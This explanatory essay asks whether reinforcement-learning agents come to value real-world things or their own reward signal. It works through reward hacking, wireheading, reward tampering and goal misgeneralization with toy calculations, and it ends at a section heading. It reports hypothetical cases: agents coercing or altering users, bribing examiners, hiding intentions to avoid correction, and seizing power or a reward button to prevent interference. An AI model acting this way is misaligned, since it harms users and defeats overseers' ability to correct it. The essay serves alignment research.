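# Can an agent learn to care about the real world from reward alone, or must it inherit that concern?

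## The disagreement and the terms needed to follow it

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by reward. The agent may be a program, a robot or, on some accounts, an animal or a person. It acts and receives a number called the reward, and a learning rule then adjusts the agent so that it earns more reward in future. Researchers disagree about what such an agent comes to want. Some expect it to want only the reward, while others expect it to want the things that used to come with the reward, such as food, a finished job or a friend's company. People care about more than their own feelings. They either learned that concern from reward within their own lives or must have got it from evolution or other people.

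Both answers appear in an online discussion from 2025. That April, Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AI safety at the research organisation Astera, published *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a critique of a book chapter by David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning. A reader wondered why people sometimes turn down effortless pleasure. After several rounds of comments, the reader tentatively proposed that an agent can care about the world only if it "inherits" the caring from some other process, "by makeup or imitation". Byrnes replied that agents trained by reward ordinarily want real things, namely the noticeable things that came just before reward in their past, and that he was not sure why anyone would expect otherwise.

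Caring about the world here means choosing between futures by what happens in them, even when the agent expects the same feelings or the same reward in each. The commenter's claim, the inheritance view, is that an agent's own reward learning cannot produce this kind of caring, so an outside process must supply it. An agent's makeup is whatever it has before it learns anything. An animal's makeup includes its body, reflexes, innate drives and learning rules.

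### How a reward-trained agent learns and chooses

An agent learns in a loop. It receives an observation (a camera image, a smell, the position on a board) and picks an action, and the environment changes. A rule called the reward function turns what happened into a number. For a chess program, the rule might give 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The programmer fixes the rule, and the program's learning does not alter it. The counterpart in an animal is a set of innate drives. Byrnes's partial list for humans includes eating when hungry and feeling liked or admired as positive, and pain and suffocation as negative. The reward signal is the number that reaches the learner. The rule and the signal are separate because some wire, nerve or piece of software has to carry the number, and an agent could in principle interfere with that carrier.

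Textbooks usually set the agent the aim of making a discounted sum of future rewards as large as possible:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The agent cannot see future rewards, so it learns an estimate of them. This estimate is the value function, V, which gives each situation a score for how good it is to be there. Temporal difference learning, a standard way of building the estimate, corrects it after every step. When the agent moves from situation s to situation s′ and receives reward r, the rule is

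V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

where α sets the size of the correction. The bracket measures how much better or worse things turned out than the agent had estimated.

Suppose a rat enters a kitchen, comes to an open cupboard and gets a reward of 1 for eating what is inside. Let α be 0.5 and γ be 0.9, and let every value start at zero. On the first visit, the value of the open cupboard rises to 0.5, while the value of the kitchen stays at zero because the cupboard was still worth nothing when the rat walked in. On the second visit, the kitchen's value rises to 0.225 and the cupboard's to 0.75. Value spreads backwards in this way from the reward, which trains the rat to value the things that reliably come before it, here the cupboard and the kitchen.

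Many agents also plan, using a learned world-model to predict what would follow from an action and the value function to judge the predicted results. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes describes learning as a process that makes the world-model good at predicting the world and the value function good at predicting the reward. But the agent chooses a plan using only the value function's estimate, which the reward function can correct only after the agent has carried out the plan. The estimate can therefore differ from the actual reward for a plan the agent has never tried. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent has learned a goal that fitted the reward in training but departs from it in a new situation. Byrnes's favourite human example is a person who refuses an addictive drug without ever having tried it.

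Byrnes does not think that brains compute a discounted sum. On his account, an idea such as going to the candy store comes to mind and seems good or bad at that moment. Thinking of the store also brings up the thought of eating candy. That thought has become attractive because eating candy came just before reward in the past, so the person goes to the store. Byrnes thinks a forecast of how one will feel later may also enter into the decision, but doesn't have to.

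### The inheritance argument

The commenter's reasoning runs as follows.

1. People choose between futures by what will actually happen in them. They do so even when they expect to feel the same whichever future comes about.
2. An agent's own reward learning tracks only what the agent will feel. (In some settings, such as one where every mistake is fatal, it cannot get started at all.)
3. An agent's own reward learning therefore cannot be the source of a concern for what happens apart from the agent's feelings.
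4. People have that concern, so they got it from somewhere else: from evolution, through their makeup, or from culture and other minds, through imitation.
5. Anyone who wants an artificial agent to care about human flourishing should likewise look to its makeup or to imitation, and not to some clever scheme of reward.

Byrnes accepts that people choose based on what they expect to happen. But he rejects the claim that reward learning tracks only feelings, and the rest of the argument depends on that claim.

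The word "tracks" could mean that the reward signal is the only thing that corrects the value function, which is true, or that the value function is about the reward signal, which does not follow. A child may learn the word "dog" entirely from an adult's yes and no, but the word still refers to dogs rather than to the adult's approval. Similarly, the rat may come to want the cupboard even though only reward shaped that want. So the argument needs a further premise, that learning will eventually shift the agent's wants from the cupboard to the signal. The commenter supplied one later in the thread by arguing that a more intelligent agent would look past the object to the source of its reward. That is a claim about what happens to a concern over time, and it is weaker than the claim that no such concern can form.

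### Two buttons and a rabbit

The commenter offered a test case for the opening step. A person can press button A, which makes a rabbit disappear, or button B, which does the same but painfully. They take an amnesia pill afterward, so they expect to feel exactly the same later whichever button they press, with no guilt and no memory of the choice. Someone who still prefers A is choosing based on what happens to the rabbit.

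Under the textbook aim, if reward depends only on how the chooser feels after the pill, the discounted sum of reward is the same for both buttons, and an agent with perfectly accurate estimates of its future reward would have no reason to prefer either. An agent with a learned value function may well have a reason to. If sights and sounds of animals in pain came before unpleasant experiences in its past, the thought of a rabbit in pain will have a low score, and the plan that contains it will look worse. The low score is wrong as a forecast of reward, since no penalty will follow, but it is still the agent's preference.

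In another explanation available to Byrnes, the thought itself produces reward or penalty. A person who pictures the hurt rabbit feels bad while picturing it, before pressing any button or taking any pill. Under the temporal difference rule, a learned aversion should weaken if the agent keeps pressing B without penalty, but it need not weaken if innate circuitry renews it each time the thought occurs.

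A sceptic can object that the chooser is only avoiding the discomfort of pressing B, because the commenter's case makes future feelings equal but leaves present ones unequal. A stricter version would offer the chooser a drug beforehand that makes pressing B perfectly comfortable. Someone who cared only about comfort would be willing to take the drug and then press either button, while someone who cared about the rabbit would press A with or without it. The stricter version isolates what the definition of caring about the world is meant to capture, although neither version alone shows where the caring came from.

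### Lifetimes and generations

Learning and selection both shape an animal's behaviour. Learning changes an individual's brain in response to its experience, and the results are lost when it dies unless others pick them up. Selection works across generations. Animals with some genes leave more descendants than animals with others, so later animals are born with a different makeup, but no individual receives feedback from this process. The commenter regarded evolution as a kind of reinforcement learning that survives the death of any one creature, and held that it accounts for most of human behaviour, with culture built on it and only a thin layer of personal learning on top of that.

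Byrnes instead argues in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* that learning within a lifetime builds human intelligence from scratch. Evolution, he says, provided the learning algorithms, the network architecture and the reward functions, along with various abilities unrelated to intelligence. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* makes the related proposal that evolution probably built many highly specific training signals into the brain, each helping part of the cortex learn what the animal needs in its own surroundings.

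Both parties agree that evolution wrote the human reward function, but this leaves unclear whether a concern should be called inherited or learned. Suppose a person is born with a drive that makes others' distress unpleasant, and learns from it to look after a particular neighbour. The commenter can say that the person inherited the concern, Byrnes can say that the person learned it from reward, and both descriptions fit the facts. If every contribution from a reward function counts as inheritance, the inheritance view is true of all reinforcement learners, since no learner writes its own reward function before it starts, and the view rules nothing out. To have content, the view must make the stronger claim that learning from a reward function cannot produce care for things in the world, whoever or whatever wrote the function. Evidence for that claim would have to show either that the concern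 was present before reward learning could have produced it, or that reward learning failed to produce it even under highly favourable conditions.

### Copying as an algorithm and copying out of desire

The inheritance view also names imitation as a source, and the two parties again meant different things by it. In the technical sense, imitation learning is an algorithm that adjusts a learner directly towards demonstrated behaviour, with no reward involved. Pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, works this way. The model learns to predict human text, and if it has learned to predict the letter "a" at some point in a text, it will also output "a" there. Byrnes points out that people cannot imitate this directly. When a person watches someone else, their brain predicts sights and sounds, but acting requires commands to their own muscles, and there is no simple translation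 between the two.

People copy one another all the time, and Byrnes thinks they do so because they want to. You are more likely to try skateboarding if someone you admire takes it up, and less likely if someone you despise does. An algorithm that converted observations into behaviour would not by itself show that difference. The commenter thought that most human learning is imitation, and gave the example of children picking up language from parents and peers. Byrnes replied that he fully agrees that culture is important and disputes only the mechanism, which he thinks is reward learning driven partly by a wish to fit in and be liked.

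Even if Byrnes is right about the mechanism, a child may still get the content of a concern from other people. Reward learning would then explain why the child adopted the concern, and culture would explain why it was this one. The mechanism matters more for artificial agents. A program can copy people without any motive to do so if its training algorithm makes it copy, but one that learns purely from reward will copy them only if it finds that copying helps it get reward, or if somebody has built the equivalent of a social drive into its reward function.

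### "Behavioral" and "behaviorist"

The commenter wrote that reinforcement learning by itself can only teach an agent to care about "behavioral reward", and attributed the phrase to Byrnes. Byrnes's term was "behaviorist", and he meant something else by it. He calls a reward behaviourist if it depends only on what an observer could see from outside, and not on what the agent is thinking. Examples are a point for each press of a button on the wall and a payment for each parcel delivered. He believes the human reward function is partly non-behaviourist, because innate circuits respond to what a person has in mind. That would explain why many people take no pleasure in the prospect of winning admiration by pretending. Byrnes adds that this part of the brain is poorly understood and that he does not yet know how it works.

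The commenter used the phrase to mean what the agent will feel. This nearly reverses Byrnes's meaning, since feelings are internal and a behaviourist reward depends on external events. An agent that cared about the events behind a behaviourist reward would care about parcels arriving, which is a concern about the world, though a narrow one. The commenter also took non-behaviourist reward to be the likely explanation of the rabbit case. Byrnes thinks it is one possible explanation, but he doesn't think an agent needs it to want real things. He thinks ordinary temporal difference learning produces such wants by default, when the programmer sets it up properly.

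### Grounded rewards and the objection to them

Silver and Sutton's chapter, "Welcome to the Era of Experience", prompted the exchange. They expect future agents to reach superhuman ability mainly by learning from their own experience and much less from human data, so they have to say where the rewards will come from. They propose grounding rewards in measurable facts about the world, such as costs, error rates, exam results, heart rate or energy consumption. A user would state a broad aim, and a neural network would select and combine these signals to suit it. For "improve my fitness", the reward might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. For help with learning Spanish, it might be the user's exam results. The user's reports of satisfaction would then adjust the network over time, so that a small amount of human feedback could steer a large amount of independent learning.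 Silver and Sutton describe this as optimisation on two levels, where the top level optimises user feedback and the lower level optimises the grounded signals. They offer it as a sketch and say that other approaches may also work.

Byrnes agrees that agents of this type are probably coming, but thinks the plan for steering them would fail, mainly because it invites reward hacking, or earning high reward in a way the designer did not intend. An agent with the fitness reward could force its user to exercise endlessly, or strap the step counter to a paint shaker. An agent with the Spanish reward could bribe the examiner. Silver had suggested in a podcast interview that a system attentive to human distress would change course once it began to cause distress. Byrnes answers that the agent could score just as well by forcing or altering people to show fewer signs of distress. He argues that the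 upper level of feedback does not help if every reward function it can choose from leads somewhere dangerous. Programmers can correct such behaviour for now by switching the agent off and editing the reward, but a sufficiently good planner would foresee the correction and prepare for it, for instance by hiding its intentions. Byrnes also does not expect kindness to appear unprompted. An agent with no social drives that sees a man queue for ice cream learns that queuing gets you ice cream, but does not come to want to fit in with the queue or treat the man well.

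This objection differs from the inheritance view, although both are pessimistic about reward. The agent that forces its user to exercise may care a great deal about real footsteps and a real heartbeat. Its fault is that it cares about nothing else in the user's life, not that it has retreated into its own reward signal. Wireheading is a narrower failure, in which an agent obtains reward by acting on the signal or its channel instead of bringing about what the reward was supposed to track. Byrnes treats it as one form of reward hacking. The step counter on the paint shaker is a borderline case, because the agent tampers with a measuring instrument but not with its own circuitry.

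### Three questions

Much of the confusion in the exchange goes away once three questions are kept apart:

1. Can reward learning produce any concern for the world?
2. Can it produce the concern that a designer wants?
3. Does the concern last once the agent understands its own reward?

The two positions conflict directly on whether a reward-trained agent can form any concern for the real world. The commenter denies that it can, using the words "can only", while Byrnes regards such concern as the normal outcome. One clear case of a reward-trained agent wanting something external for its own sake would refute the denial, however trivial or unwelcome that thing was. The commenter gave some ground by allowing that a moderately clever agent might come to care about a reward button itself.

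They disagree much less about whether reward can produce the concern a designer wants. Byrnes says that neither he nor anyone else has a plan for a reward function that would make a powerful agent safe. He guesses that a solution exists, partly because some humans, including very capable and ambitious ones, seem to have good values, and he believes those humans are reinforcement learners. He also says innate drives seem to have fairly predictable effects on adult desires across a range of upbringings, though perhaps not in extreme cases such as feral children. The commenter claimed only that plans relying solely on the agent's own learning will tend towards wireheading, not that every plan must fail. The example of kind humans doesn't support Byrnes's guess for someone who denies that human kindness came from reward learning.

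Byrnes is also talking only about agents that get all or nearly all of their behaviour from reinforcement learning and that keep learning as they act. Current language models get much of theirs from human text, and for that reason he thinks their apparent niceness is some evidence of real niceness.

The two still disagree most about whether a concern lasts. The arrangement looked brittle to the commenter, because each gain in intelligence would bring the agent's attention a little closer to the source of its reward. Byrnes concedes that wireheading is an attractor, in the sense that an agent that tries it once will want it again. But the agent decides whether to try it using the value function it already has, which may rate the plan as a disaster. He doubts that anyone gets hooked on a drug just by understanding how it works.

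## A reward button and the wire behind it

Byrnes and the commenter used an imaginary machine to debate whether a concern lasts. A red button sits on a wall, and an agent receives a reward of 1 whenever anyone, including the agent, presses it. Behind the wall, a wire runs from the button to the circuit that delivers the reward. The agent can see the button and knows about the wire. Byrnes stipulates that it also understands how such buttons work and keeps a drawer of them in its basement for its own projects.

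Each press sets off a short chain of events. The button goes down, current flows through the wire, and the number 1 reaches the learner. These events normally happen together, so watching the agent press the button doesn't reveal which one it wants. Its preference would show if it were offered a way to get the later events without the earlier ones. An agent that wants the current would break open the wall and short the wire by connecting it straight to a power source. An agent that wants the number would do the same, or write the number into its own memory if it could do so safely. An agent that wants the press would refuse both options.

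Byrnes expects the agent to want the button pressed and to seize control of it if it can, but not necessarily to bypass it. The commenter expects a clever enough agent to eventually bypass the button and trigger the reward circuit directly. A lasting desire to have the button pressed, however useless, would be enough to refute the view that an agent must inherit its concern for the real world.

### The case for the reward

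An agent that pursues the textbook aim of maximizing reward values the button only as a source of reward. If pressing the button brings a reward of 1 and shorting the wire brings 10, and the agent knows this, then pressing the button is a mistake by the agent's own standard.

Ring and Orseau formalized this argument in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) using a "delusion box", their term for any mechanism that lets an agent alter its own inputs before they arrive. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and writes a small program for the box. The box runs the program on whatever the world sends and passes the result to the agent. Since the reward is part of the input, the agent can have the box replace every reward with 1, the highest value allowed.

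The agent doesn't know for certain that its world contains such a box. Let P be the probability it gives to the box, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least P × 1. Leaving it alone is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1, because even in a world without a box the agent cannot earn more than 1. It will therefore use the box, at the latest, once

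P > P·r̄ + (1 − P), which rearranges to P > 1/(2 − r̄)

An agent that expects 0.5 from honest work switches when it is about 67 percent sure of the box, and one that expects 0.9 switches at about 91 percent. Any agent that expects less than 1 will switch if it becomes sure enough.

Ring and Orseau apply the same test to three other agents. A goal-seeking agent, which scores when its observations show it has reached its goal, uses the box to show itself those observations. A prediction-seeking agent, which scores by guessing its next input, feeds itself a predictable sequence. Only a knowledge-seeking agent, which tries to rule out as many hypotheses about the world as possible, avoids constant use of the box, because it learns nothing from input it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau conclude that the other agents have no inherent interest in their environment. They present their results as "statements"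 supported by "arguments" and claim full proofs only where they could give them.

The agents in this paper are variants of AIXI, a mathematical ideal that weighs every computable world and could not run on any real computer. Ring and Orseau also defined the reinforcement-learning agent as one that maximises reward. Their argument shows what such an agent would do with a delusion box, but it doesn't show that training by reward produces a reward-maximiser.

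### Two explanations that fit every past reward

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne tried to reach a similar conclusion about agents that have to learn how their world works. In their 2022 paper, *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*, they imagine a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 showing how good the state of the world is. A camera films the display, software reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward.

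In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen describes two models the agent might form. In the distal model, the reward equals the number on the box, while in the proximal model it equals the number the camera records. In the button case, the distal model is that reward follows the press, and the proximal model is that reward follows the current. As long as nothing has come between the box and the camera, both models fit every past reward equally well, and more data of the same kind cannot show which is correct.

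The agent can test the distal model with an experiment. It could hold a sheet of paper with a 1 written on it in front of the camera while the box shows 0.3. The reward must be 1, because the agent receives the number from the camera, so the distal model is false. From then on, an agent that maximises reward has reason to care about what the camera records but not about the box.

The paper makes six assumptions:

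1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its environment, including where its reward comes from, at least as well as a human does.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it will gather information when the benefit exceeds the cost.
3. It has no large built-in bias against the proximal model.
4. An experiment that separates the two models costs little.
5. If no theoretical argument rules an achievement out, an agent with a rich enough choice of actions can probably manage it.
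6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a weaker one at any game that it is possible to win.

The first four lead the agent to pursue the number the camera sees instead of the number on the box. The last two lead from there to a catastrophe in which the agent seizes enough power to make sure nobody ever interferes with the camera. The interviewer asked why the agent wouldn't just hack its own code, which sounds easier than taking over the world. Cohen replied that if the agent did only that, it would expect people to switch it off the next day.

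For the button, the third assumption matters most, and Cohen accepts that it can fail. For a chess program, "I get reward when I win" is a much simpler theory than one about a planet with a computer on it that simulates chess. He thinks an agent that works in the real world is different, because it already needs a detailed model of computers and cameras, and the proximal model adds little complexity to that. The second assumption can fail too, and Cohen has designed an agent for which it does.

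The argument also requires that the agent choose its actions to get reward. The list omits this premise, but Cohen builds it into his description of reinforcement learning. Without it, an agent could run the paper experiment, correctly learn that its reward follows the camera, and still want the number on the box to be high. The experiment corrects a belief about what causes reward, but it changes what the agent wants only if the agent already wanted reward.

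### Plans that no reward has yet touched

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, disputed this premise in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it would reliably skip the task to get the reward rather than do the task for no reward. In his view, reward strengthens whatever in the agent led to it. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button each time it puts trash in a can. When the reward arrives, the robot's network is processing information about trash and cans, so the update strengthens its tendency to spot trash and pick it up.

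Later the robot learns that the button causes these updates and considers pressing it. Turner questions why it would, since none of its past rewards strengthened a habit of seeking updates. The robot also has a reason to refuse, because pressing the button would gradually turn it into a machine that no longer puts trash away.

Turner concedes that if an agent already thinks "this will be rewarding" as it acts, reward will strengthen that thought and the agent may become a reward optimiser. He expects intelligent agents to care somewhat about reward, but less than about other things. He also agrees that AIXI would seize its reward, but doubts that any real trained system approaches AIXI in the limit. In 2023 he added a note that the essay is about model-free policy-gradient methods, which directly adjust an agent's tendencies to act, without a learned model of the world. The agent with the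 button plans with such a model, so Turner's argument does not automatically apply to it.

Byrnes's point that an agent judges wireheading by the values it already has does apply to planners. The following numbers are an invented illustration. The agent has two options, pressing the button and shorting the wire, and nothing relevant happens after either, so the temporal difference rule loses its term for the next situation:

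V(option) ← V(option) + α[r − V(option)]

Let the learning rate α be 0.5. A press brings a reward of 1, and shorting the wire would bring 10.

| What happens | Value of pressing | Value of the wire |
|---|---|---|
| Before any learning | 0 | 0 |
| First press, reward 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Second press, reward 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Third press, reward 1 | 0.875 | 0 |
| One trial of the wire, reward 10 | 0.875 | 5 |

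After the first press, an agent that always takes the higher-valued option will keep pressing the button. It never tries the wire, so it never learns from the reward of 10. A single trial of the wire would reverse the choice, and further trials would raise the wire's value to 7.5 and then 8.75. Byrnes calls wireheading an attractor in this sense.

The result depends on the wire's reward, the starting values and how the agent explores. If the wire gave a reward of only 1, the same as the button, one trial would raise its estimated value to 0.5 and the agent would go back to pressing the button, so the trap requires a wire that gives more reward. Programmers sometimes start every option at a high value to encourage exploration. If both options started at 2, the first press would lower the button's estimated value to 1.5 and the agent would try the wire next. An agent that explores at random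 would also find the wire eventually. With a 1 percent chance of trying it at each step, the agent would have about a 63 percent chance of trying it within 100 steps.

Convergence theorems guarantee that certain learning algorithms eventually find the behaviour that earns the most reward. Turner points out that if such a guarantee applied to people, their learning would send them across the world to take a sufficiently rewarding drug. The guarantees need conditions that real life does not meet. An agent that tried every action at least once would soon kill itself, so he expects capable agents to explore selectively and to leave wireheading alone. He advises trainers to keep the button away from the agent until the agent can foresee what pressing it would do. This advice implies that the outcome depends partly on whether the agent can reason about the wire by the time it reaches it.

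### Which link in the chain gets the credit

The table treats the button and the wire as separate options with separate values. But an agent that knows how the button works may think of the current every time it presses the button. The commenter raised this problem by asking whether the agent would still care about the button if it had known about wires during training, or whether that depends on the order in which it learns things.

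A slightly richer illustration answers the question. Let B be 1 when a plan or event includes a button press and 0 when it doesn't. Let C be the amount of current in the wire, with 1 for an ordinary press. The agent gives each feature a weight and adds up the results:

V = w_B × B + w_C × C

After each event, each weight changes by α[r − V] times the value of its feature, so only the weights of features that were present are updated.

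Suppose the agent has both ideas from the start and both weights are zero. On the first press the estimate is 0 and the reward is 1, so with α at 0.5 each weight rises to 0.5. The estimate for a press is now 1, so the error is zero and learning stops with the credit split evenly.

Now suppose the agent at first has no concept of the current. After many presses, the button's weight is practically 1. If the agent then discovers the wire, it already predicts the reward on the next press, so the error is practically zero and the wire gets practically no credit. If it discovers the wire after only three presses, the button's weight is 0.875, and the remaining error of 0.125 adds 0.0625 to each feature's weight on the next press.

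The difference matters when the agent considers a plan it has never tried, such as sending ten times the normal current through the wire without touching the button.

| When the agent learns of the wire | Weight of button | Weight of current | Value of a press | Value of shorting the wire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |
| After three presses | 0.9375 | 0.0625 | 1 | 0.625 |
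| After many presses | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

So the order of learning matters. An agent that knew about the current from the start wants to short the wire before it has ever done so, whereas one that learned about the button first does not. Shorting the wire is worth 5 only if the agent assumes that ten times the current is ten times as good. If it registered only whether there was current, shorting the wire would be worth 0.5, and the agent would still prefer to press the button.

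The psychologist Leon Kamin found the same pattern in rats in the late 1960s. He taught rats that a noise came before an electric shock, then paired the noise with a light before the shock. These rats showed little fear of the light alone, while rats trained with the noise and light together from the start did fear it. Psychologists call this blocking.

Byrnes refers to blocking in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* and calls the principle "Finders Keepers". A child learns that eating candy predicts reward. Years later, they learn that certain signals in the brain predict it too, but they don't come to crave those signals, because candy already accounts for the reward. Byrnes gives two other reasons why the reward signal might not get credit. Credit may go mainly to things that come slightly before a surprise, and the signal arrives too late. Learning may also favour simple features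 of what the agent senses over things it can only infer, though he is unsure how this works.

Byrnes assumes an agent that already understands the wiring, which puts it in the top row of the table, where blocking gives no protection. His case that the button gets more credit than the current therefore has to rely on timing and on the agent seeing the button but only inferring the current. He does not claim that these are always enough. He distinguishes a weak wireheading drive, in which the agent wants more reward other things being equal, from a strong one, in which it wants nothing else. He expects the weak kind, since food, friendship and much else compete for the credit, and he thinks nearly all humans have it. He says a robot with a literal remote-control reward button might or might not want to grab the remote.

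### A coin at the end of the level

In an early video-game experiment, credit went to something that merely accompanied the source of reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained small neural networks to play CoinRun from screen pixels. The player starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin ends the round and gives the only reward, which is 10. In training, the coin was always against the wall at the right-hand end, but the levels differed in other ways, so the networks couldn't just memorise a route.

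In the test, the researchers put the coin at a random place that the player could reach. The agents still dodged obstacles skilfully, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. A player that runs right will hit some coins by accident, so the researchers worked out how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. The agents missed the visible coin slightly less often, which means they had not ignored it completely. Because the agents were still skilful, the researchers classed the failure as goal misgeneralization.

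*CoinRun* (2023) reran the experiment with 100,000 generated levels and 200 million training steps. The agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of test levels and a baseline agent in 55.50 percent, a small difference that may only reflect better avoidance of monsters and lava. Slight changes to the training had a large effect. Langosco and colleagues found that agents went for the coin far more reliably when just 2 percent of their training levels had it in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a separate replication in which agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect coins anywhere.

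Two other games gave similar results. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time. In another maze, the agent had to collect keys to open chests, and only the chests gave reward. Keys were scarce in training, but when the researchers supplied twice as many keys as chests, the agent often collected every key before opening the remaining chests. It kept pursuing what had been a means to reward, even though the spare keys were useless and the delay reduced its reward.

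These agents pursued things in their games that had coincided with reward, as Turner and Byrnes would expect. But the evidence is limited. None of the agents could detect or tamper with its own reward, so the games contain nothing like the wire. The agents had also stopped learning before they were tested. An agent that continued to learn would have learned that reaching the end of the level without the coin earned no reward.

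It is also unclear to what extent the agents had goals. Langosco and colleagues treat an agent as goal-directed if the pursuit of some reward explains its movements better than an unguided program does. The two parts of their CoinRun network learned different goals. The part that chose the moves learned to go right, while the part that estimated value learned to favour a location. Byrnes's account relies on a planner that uses its value function, but these agents did not plan that way.

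### One step nearer the reward

The 2 percent result also supports the opposing view. A few exceptions were enough to get the agents to pursue the coin, the true source of reward, instead of the end of the level. If the button and the current were separated in a few cases, an agent might likewise come to pursue the wire instead of the button.

The commenter described how what an agent cares about would change with its intelligence. A very dim agent would enjoy videos of the button being pressed. A brighter one would care about the actual button, and a slightly brighter one still would notice the wire and follow it to its own reward circuit. A designer would have to make the agent bright enough to care about the actual button but not bright enough to notice the wire.

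Byrnes replied that an agent that keeps learning would soon lose interest in the videos, since no reward follows them. He compared it to a jazz lover with depression who puts on some music, gets no enjoyment from it and turns it off. But the same process can also make the agent lose interest in the button. The agent that learned about the button first starts with weights of 1 for the button and 0 for the current. Suppose faulty wiring makes dead presses, which produce no current and no reward, alternate with live ones. After three rounds of a dead press followed by a live one, the button's weight has fallen to 0.42 and the current's has risen to 0.58. If this goes on, the weights approach 0 and 1. The agent can thus learn from an unreliable button what it would learn from Cohen's experiment, even without curiosity.

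Byrnes's answer is that the agent might come to value the pressing of a working button, which predicts the reward from live and dead presses as well as the current does. He describes an agent that thinks pressing the wired-up button is the best thing in the world. Shorting the wire would destroy what this agent values most and brainwash it into no longer caring. Byrnes says the agent makes no factual error, since it knows where its reward comes from and wants something else. Only current without a press would show whether the working button or the current is the better predictor, and the agent would have to cause that itself or come across it by accident.

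A more intelligent agent could still come to value the wire through reasoning alone. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx argues that inference can change what someone values without a new reward. For example, a person who wants a donut may want it less after reading that it has 600 calories. On this view, the value an agent assigns to a wire it has never tried need not stay at 0. But the calorie count puts off someone who already cares about calories, and learning that the wire carries the reward would similarly attract an agent that already cares about reward. De Font Reaulx also treats reward signals as observations about an underlying value. An agent that did the same would have reason to dismiss the signal from a shorted wire as a false reading.

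Imagined practice is a bigger problem for Byrnes's argument. Cohen points out that an agent with a good model of the world can train its behaviour on hypothetical situations as well as real ones. If the agent imagines shorting the wire, predicts a reward of 10 and learns from the prediction as if it had happened, the wire's value goes from 0 to 5 without the agent ever trying it. The outcome then depends on how the agent predicts reward in cases it has never experienced, which differs between reinforcement learning designs. If it calculates the reward from an accurate physical model of its own circuits, it will predict 10. If it has only associations from past experience, its prediction will depend on how the credit was shared between the button and the current.

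Cohen also argues that a capable agent has to pursue reward deliberately. Suppose an agent plays a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. To do well, it has to spend the first few rounds of each game finding out what is rewarded and then pursue that. Turner partly agrees, writing that a broad range of tasks could strengthen an agent's thoughts about reward because reward is what the tasks have in common.

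The credit-sharing example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose the agent has nine different jobs that all deliver reward through the same wire, and it learns about the jobs and the current together, with every weight starting at zero. If it keeps working through all nine, each job ends up with a weight of 0.1 and the current with 0.9. A single button is therefore an easy case for Byrnes, and an agent with many unrelated tasks, such as a language model trained further by reward, is a harder one. Even then, the common feature could be success at whatever the agent is doing rather than the current, which is how people usually approach a new game.

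### Agents that judge futures by present values

A designer who doesn't want to rely on the order of learning can change what the agent maximises. The philosopher Daniel Dewey proposed this in *Learning What to Value* (2011). As *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) summarises his objection to reward, reinforcement learners will alter their environments to get it, whether or not this achieves what their designers wanted. Dewey's alternative is an observation-utility agent. It has a utility function U, which assigns a score to a whole history of actions and observations, and it rates each available action by

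value of an action = the sum, over all possible histories h, of P(h | action) × U(h)

where P(h | action) is the probability of that history if the agent takes the action. The agent works out the scores itself, so no reward arrives from outside for it to intercept. Suppose U counts button presses, and the agent considers rewriting U so that every future scores a million. It evaluates this plan with the U it has now. If the rewritten agent would stop pressing, the plan scores close to zero and the agent rejects it.

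*Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, recommends a related principle called current-RF (reward function) optimization. The agent scores every predicted future by its current reward function, including futures in which that function has changed. This removes the incentive to tamper with the function.

The agent may still have an incentive to falsify its own observations. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) treats this as a separate problem and gives the hypothetical example of a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver. The bug makes the car appear to have arrived, so it stops driving. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent has the same weakness because its fixed goal refers only to what it observes, so false observations satisfy it. *Model-based Utility Functions* proposes calculating utility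 from the agent's model of its environment instead. An agent that knew it had faked its camera view would then gain nothing by doing so.

When Byrnes's planner makes a choice, it behaves much like an observation-utility agent, because its current values determine whether it shorts the wire. The difference is that reward continues to change the planner's values afterwards, so a single accident with the wire could undo them. An agent that understood this might seize its reward button to protect its values rather than to get reward. Turner quotes a remark by his collaborator Quintin Pope that an AI would probably want to control its reward button just to keep its values from being changed in ways it would not endorse.

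Dewey's agent inherits its concern through a utility function its designer gives it, while Byrnes's agent builds its value function from its own rewards. Either agent can reject the wire because the plan looks bad by its present values. So an agent can get a concern that resists wireheading by inheriting it, but the argument from present values doesn't require inheritance. Cohen thinks humans did inherit theirs. He suspects that innate instincts cancel the pull of shortcuts to reward, and that the common wish to engage with the real world is also innate.

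## Evolved agents and what selection builds into them

A programmer wrote the reward function for the agents with the button, while animals got theirs from evolution, which the commenter regarded as a better kind of learner. An animal that spent its days stimulating its own pleasure circuits might feel wonderful, but it would leave no offspring. Selection depends on the number of descendants, which an animal cannot raise by tampering with its feelings. If evolution is the process that responds to the real world, people's concern for the real world may also have come from evolution.

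### When every mistake is fatal

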